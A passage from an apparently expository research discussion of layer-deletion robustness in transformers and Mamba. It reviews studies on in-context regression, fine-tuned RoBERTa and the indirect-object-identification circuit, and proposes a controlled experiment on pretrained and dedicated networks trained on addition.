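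Training on a narrower task can also produce gradual refinement. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) studies transformers that learn to fit a linear relationship to examples in the prompt. Their predictions improve from layer to layer, much like the successive estimates of an iterative algorithm. If each step squared the remaining error, an error of 0.5 would fall to 0.25, 0.06, 0.004 and then 0.00002, and skipping one step would leave it at 0.004. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the precision required. The improvement can be shown without deleting layers, so how well these models tolerate deletions is a separate question.

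Some studies fine-tune a pretrained model on a single task. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) reports that RoBERTa, fine-tuned this way, often worked almost as well with any one layer removed. The main exception was again the first layer. RoBERTa's tolerance for losing a layer may come from its pretraining on broad text.

A pretrained model can still look robust when it is scored on only one task. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) tests Mamba on completing a sentence with the right name. Mamba is not a transformer, but its layers also add their outputs to a residual stream. The researchers repeatedly removed the layer that mattered least, and could delete about half of the layers with little effect on accuracy. They found similar robustness in GPT-2 small.

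The GPT-2 result is surprising because the known circuit for this task has heads in 11 of the model's 12 layers. Removing half the layers therefore removes at least five that contain parts of the circuit. The backup heads may compensate, or the remaining parts may be enough to choose between names. In the Mamba experiments, the score also compares only a few names with each other, so it wouldn't detect whether the model had started to rank other words above them.

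### A fair comparison

A deletion experiment could also use the two 48-layer GPT-2 XL networks that Zhou and colleagues trained on addition, only one of which was pretrained on text. Training a third network on a mixture of text and sums from the start would show whether any difference between the two comes from the breadth of the data or from learning text first.

The networks being compared should have similar accuracy before anyone deletes a layer. If one scores the right answers only slightly above the wrong ones, a small disturbance could change many of its answers. The networks should also use the same dropout and normalization. *Accelerating Training of Transformer-Based Language Models with Progressive Layer Dropping* (2020) reports that dropping layers harms models much more when normalization comes after each sublayer than when it comes before.

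To separate the effect of training from that of excess depth, researchers could compare networks with similar numbers of spare layers. Matching total layers isn't enough, because a 48-layer model trained only on addition may leave most of its layers unused. For dedicated models, researchers could train versions with different depths to find the smallest number of layers that solves the task reliably. For pretrained networks, they could estimate this number by removing layers and retraining until accuracy no longer recovers. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports training 48-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, which shows that dedicated models this deep are practical to study.

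The main measures should be accuracy on sums and the loss on answer tokens, since the loss can reveal damage before the answers change. For the networks trained on text, the researchers should also measure ordinary next-token prediction and performance on an unrelated task with one-token answers. They could then repeat the experiment with answers produced digit by digit, once giving the model its own earlier digits and once giving it the correct ones. The difference between the two results would show how much errors accumulate.

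The researchers should test each layer with deletion, mean ablation, resampling and swaps with its neighbours. Using several replacements is as important here as in a circuit search. They should first test the networks without retraining, then give each the same small amount of training on sums. They also need to train networks of the reduced depth from random weights on the same data. Addition is easy enough that a pruned network might relearn it, and this control would show how much new learning the retraining allows.

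The possible results would have different explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of model lose equally many sums, but the pretrained one still predicts ordinary text well | Dilution makes the pretrained model look more robust |
| The dedicated model loses more sums, but not when both have similar spare depth | Spare layers provide the tolerance |
| The models differ only when zeros replace a layer's output | One model depends more on constants |
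| The dedicated model loses more sums at similar spare depth with every replacement | Broad training probably makes the computation more redundant |
| The pretrained model loses more sums at similar spare depth | Its addition circuit probably depends on more of the general processing around it |
| Brief retraining restores accuracy, while the same training from random weights doesn't | The remaining layers kept much of the computation and had to adapt to the gap |

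Testing a second task would show how far the result generalises. A model can add by combining several estimates at once, but in tree search each step up the tree depends on the previous one. If a model trained only on addition still worked after layers were deleted, and one trained only on tree search did not, the structure of the task would matter at least as much as the breadth of training.
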